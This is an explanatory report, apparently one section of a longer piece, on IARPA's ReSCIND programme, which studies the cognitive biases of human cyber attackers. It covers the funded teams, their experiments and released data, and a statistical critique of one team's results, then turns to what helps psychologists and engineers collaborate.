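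Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, trace the ReSCIND programme to two earlier projects. One was the Tularosa Study, in which Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tried to study attackers' mental states experimentally. The other collected experts' opinions about which biases attackers probably have. Ferguson-Walter later became ReSCIND's programme manager.

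IARPA's April 2023 call for proposals asked teams to study hackers' psychological weaknesses through research with human participants and then build software that exploits those weaknesses, according to CyberScoop's *US intelligence research agency examines cyber psychology to outwit criminal hackers*. Engineers or psychologists working alone would have struggled to do both.

The call also divided the work so that each field depended on the other. IARPA's *ReSCIND* describes a "sensor", which estimates from ordinary network records whether an attacker is showing a particular bias, and a "trigger", like those in the GAMBiT experiments, which activates or strengthens that bias. A complete defence combines the two. Engineers building a sensor for loss aversion, for example, first need a hypothesis about how it would appear in an attacker's commands, which psychologists can test only with a network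 that records those commands.

### The five teams

IARPA awarded contracts to five lead organisations, all companies or non-university research institutes. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* and the teams' own accounts show how differently the teams approached the same problem.

| Lead organisation | Studies with people |
|---|---|
| Charles River Analytics | One-hour hacking tasks on loss aversion and base-rate neglect, with 34 people doing each |
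| GrammaTech | Funfair-themed games, then a hacking exercise of two to six hours, with students and security experts |
| Peraton Labs | Decision questionnaires with 420 and 111 people, then attacks on a simulated network |
| Raytheon | Two-day attacks on a simulated company network, with 61 people |
| SRI International | Hacking contests with 327 people, and surveys of more than 2,100 |

Peraton Labs leads the team that includes Gonzalez. According to Kish's *Leveraging Human Psychology to Thwart Cyber Attacks*, the team's university partners planned to identify biases through surveys, then test each bias in hacking contests and build cognitive models of the attackers, and finally connect the models to CyberVAN, Peraton's simulated network. The other partners are the University of Texas at El Paso and the University of Washington. Prashanth Rajivan, who leads the work at Washington, was an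 author of the 2018 experiments with altered digits.

The team moved to the simulated network in July 2025, but with few participants. IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* lists 11 participants with triggers and 16 without in the first scenario, and 11 and 12 in the second. In the first scenario, participants with triggers took an average of 15 hours and 12 minutes, and those without took 4 hours and 2 minutes. In the second, the difference was only an hour.

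A nearly fourfold delay would be a major success for a defence meant to waste attackers' time, but in a group of 11, one person can produce most of it. If ten people took 4 hours each and the eleventh left the session open for 127 hours, the average would also be about 15 hours. Individual times would show whether this happened. The team had not published its analysis when it released the data.

The Raytheon-led team that ran the GAMBiT experiments combines companies and universities. Beltz and colleagues came from Raytheon and a smaller defence contractor, from computer science departments, an electrical engineering department and an industrial engineering department, and from the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California. One of the project's later papers had a lead author from that university's business school. Beltz and colleagues list no psychology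 department among their affiliations, although a department's name doesn't show what its staff studied.

The team's common tool was PsychSim, a program for simulating people who reason about one another's beliefs. Carney and colleagues explain that the project has used it to model five biases, with a simulated defender that watches an attacker's actions and updates its estimate of each bias. To add a bias to the program, the team has to turn a psychological idea into a rule about actions on a network, which exposes disagreements that might go unnoticed when everyone uses the same word. The rule can still fit the idea poorly, as when PsychSim models loss aversion as a preference for less risky actions, which is closer to risk aversion.

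Skilled attackers are hard to recruit. For the last two groups in the GAMBiT experiments, 238 people expressed interest, 103 completed a skills test and 73 passed, but Kim and colleagues had complete data for only 33. An academic psychologist working alone would find it hard to pay for a simulated company network when fewer than half of the people who qualify provide usable data.

### How one team formed

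The SRI-led team includes the computer scientists Daniel Barbará and Giuseppe Ateniese and the psychologist Gerald Matthews, all from George Mason University in Virginia. The university's *Mason professors are researching hacker psychology to defend against cyberattacks* (2024) describes how they met. In 2021 a state cybersecurity fund asked for projects that combined security with human factors to help people create safe passwords. Amarda Shehu, who then co-directed an interdisciplinary centre at the university, thought of the three and introduced them.

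They won that grant and then worked on a project to distinguish authentic videos from deepfakes. By the time IARPA called for proposals, they had worked together for about two years. Shehu said this was her plan, since small grants let a new team produce early results that make it credible to larger funders.

Earlier contact would have helped because IARPA's timetable was short. The agency held an information day for applicants on 28 February 2023 and set a deadline of 26 May. It provided a form to help people find partners, but strangers would have had less than three months to meet, agree on a research plan and write a proposal. Matthews also brought expertise in how emotional states affect performance, a different kind of psychology from most decision research. He suggested that hackers may be anxious about getting caught or looking foolish to colleagues.

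### What ReSCIND has produced

ReSCIND's clearest product so far is data. IARPA counts more than 20 studies with human participants, and Beltz and colleagues have made the records of all three GAMBiT experiments available to other researchers. SRI's *ASCEND* links to data from hacking contests held online and at conferences in Thailand, Italy and Argentina, some of which include brain and heart recordings. The programme's testing partners have also released 1.3 terabytes of data from a first-phase contest.

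Open data matter here because some of the teams' conclusions are not secure. Kim and colleagues tested whether scores on four psychological scales predicted which techniques the GAMBiT participants used. All four scales significantly predicted technique, but the triggers did not (p = 0.189). However, the counts varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model assumed, so the standard errors are too small by a factor of √3.64, or about 1.9. This makes the tests of individual techniques less cautious, although Kim and colleagues say it makes them more so. Correcting the standard errors reduces the largest of the 12 individual effects from z = 3.59 to 1.88, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. Two of the four overall tests would remain significant.

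The same paper describes the link between a low willingness to take risks and persistence techniques as statistically significant, although Hans and colleagues found only weak evidence for it. A weak result can thus come to be presented as established within a single project, even when the two papers share several authors. People outside the project can check such claims against the released data.

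IARPA has also separated testing from development. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, run controlled experiments on the methods the teams submit. IARPA's *ReSCIND* (2024) also named a University of Maryland laboratory among the testers, but the agency's later list omits it. In the Google, MIT and Carnegie Mellon projects, the researchers who had the idea also ran the main tests.

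None of the teams' papers discussed here reports a defence working on a real network. Carney and colleagues say the definitive test is still to come. In that test, a defending program would use its estimate of an attacker's bias to choose a trigger, then measure whether the attacker's behaviour changes. So far, ReSCIND has changed how researchers study attackers more than how anyone defends against them.

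### Programmes still running in late 2026

According to the schedule on IARPA's programme page, ReSCIND should now be in its last phase. It began in late 2023 with phases of 18, 15 and 12 months, so the third would start between about July and October 2026 and end a year later. The page doesn't list the current phase, and programmes of this kind can change or end early.

In April 2026, IARPA opened five AI programmes, none of which is about attackers' psychology. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes the programmes, which cover circuit design, satellite and location data, coded language, finding where a video was filmed, and assessing neurological conditions from video. IARPA's parent office had also lost nearly 30% of its workforce, more than 500 people, before its latest layoffs, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI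 Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. Together, these developments make a successor to ReSCIND less likely, though neither shows that ReSCIND itself has stopped.

At Carnegie Mellon, the Army's grant on robust learning was due to end in 2026, and the university's share of ReSCIND runs to 2027. Only the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making has funding planned into 2028. Until 2027, the NSF is also supporting a project with Gonzalez on designing and running buildings. These are the only two NSF grants on her list that extend beyond 2026, and neither is for security. If no new grant replaces the military and intelligence money, her laboratory could keep its ties to machine learning but do much less work on attacks.

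### Conditions the collaborations share

All four projects had a task that both fields could use, so psychologists and engineers could work from the same measurements even if they disagreed about the explanation. Google's researchers showed the same altered photographs to neural networks and people, and MIT's researchers compared neural networks with monkeys and people. Gonzalez's team used a game that a mathematical model, a cognitive model and a person could all play. The ReSCIND teams used simulated computer networks and hacking contests.

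Several of the projects also included someone with experience of both fields. Mozer, Gonzalez and Ferguson-Walter could each judge work in either one, which is the role the National Academies intended for the "translators" they recommended. Earlier working relationships were also common, such as those between the two departments at Carnegie Mellon and among the three professors at George Mason.

A funder's requirement to include both disciplines seems useful but not essential. IARPA required both, and the Army paid for four of Gonzalez's projects through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, a US defence scheme for combining fields. Google and MIT had no such requirement, but they had researchers from both fields nearby. The requirement probably matters most where potential partners work for different organisations and have no other reason to meet. Planned data sharing is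 also most prominent in ReSCIND, where a public agency paid for it.

These similarities can't show what makes a collaboration succeed, because teams rarely publish accounts of projects that collapse. Suppose that nine in ten successful teams had worked together before. That would be no reason to recommend working with past collaborators if nine in ten failed teams had also worked together before. Shehu's introduction worked, but counting only successes doesn't show how many other introductions led to nothing.

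IARPA could do better because it ran an open competition and should have records of the teams it rejected. Researchers could find out how many of those teams included both disciplines, how many had worked together before, and how many continued without the money. If most of the rejected teams broke up, the funding probably kept the winning teams together. If many continued and produced similar work, shared interests may matter more than the requirement to collaborate.
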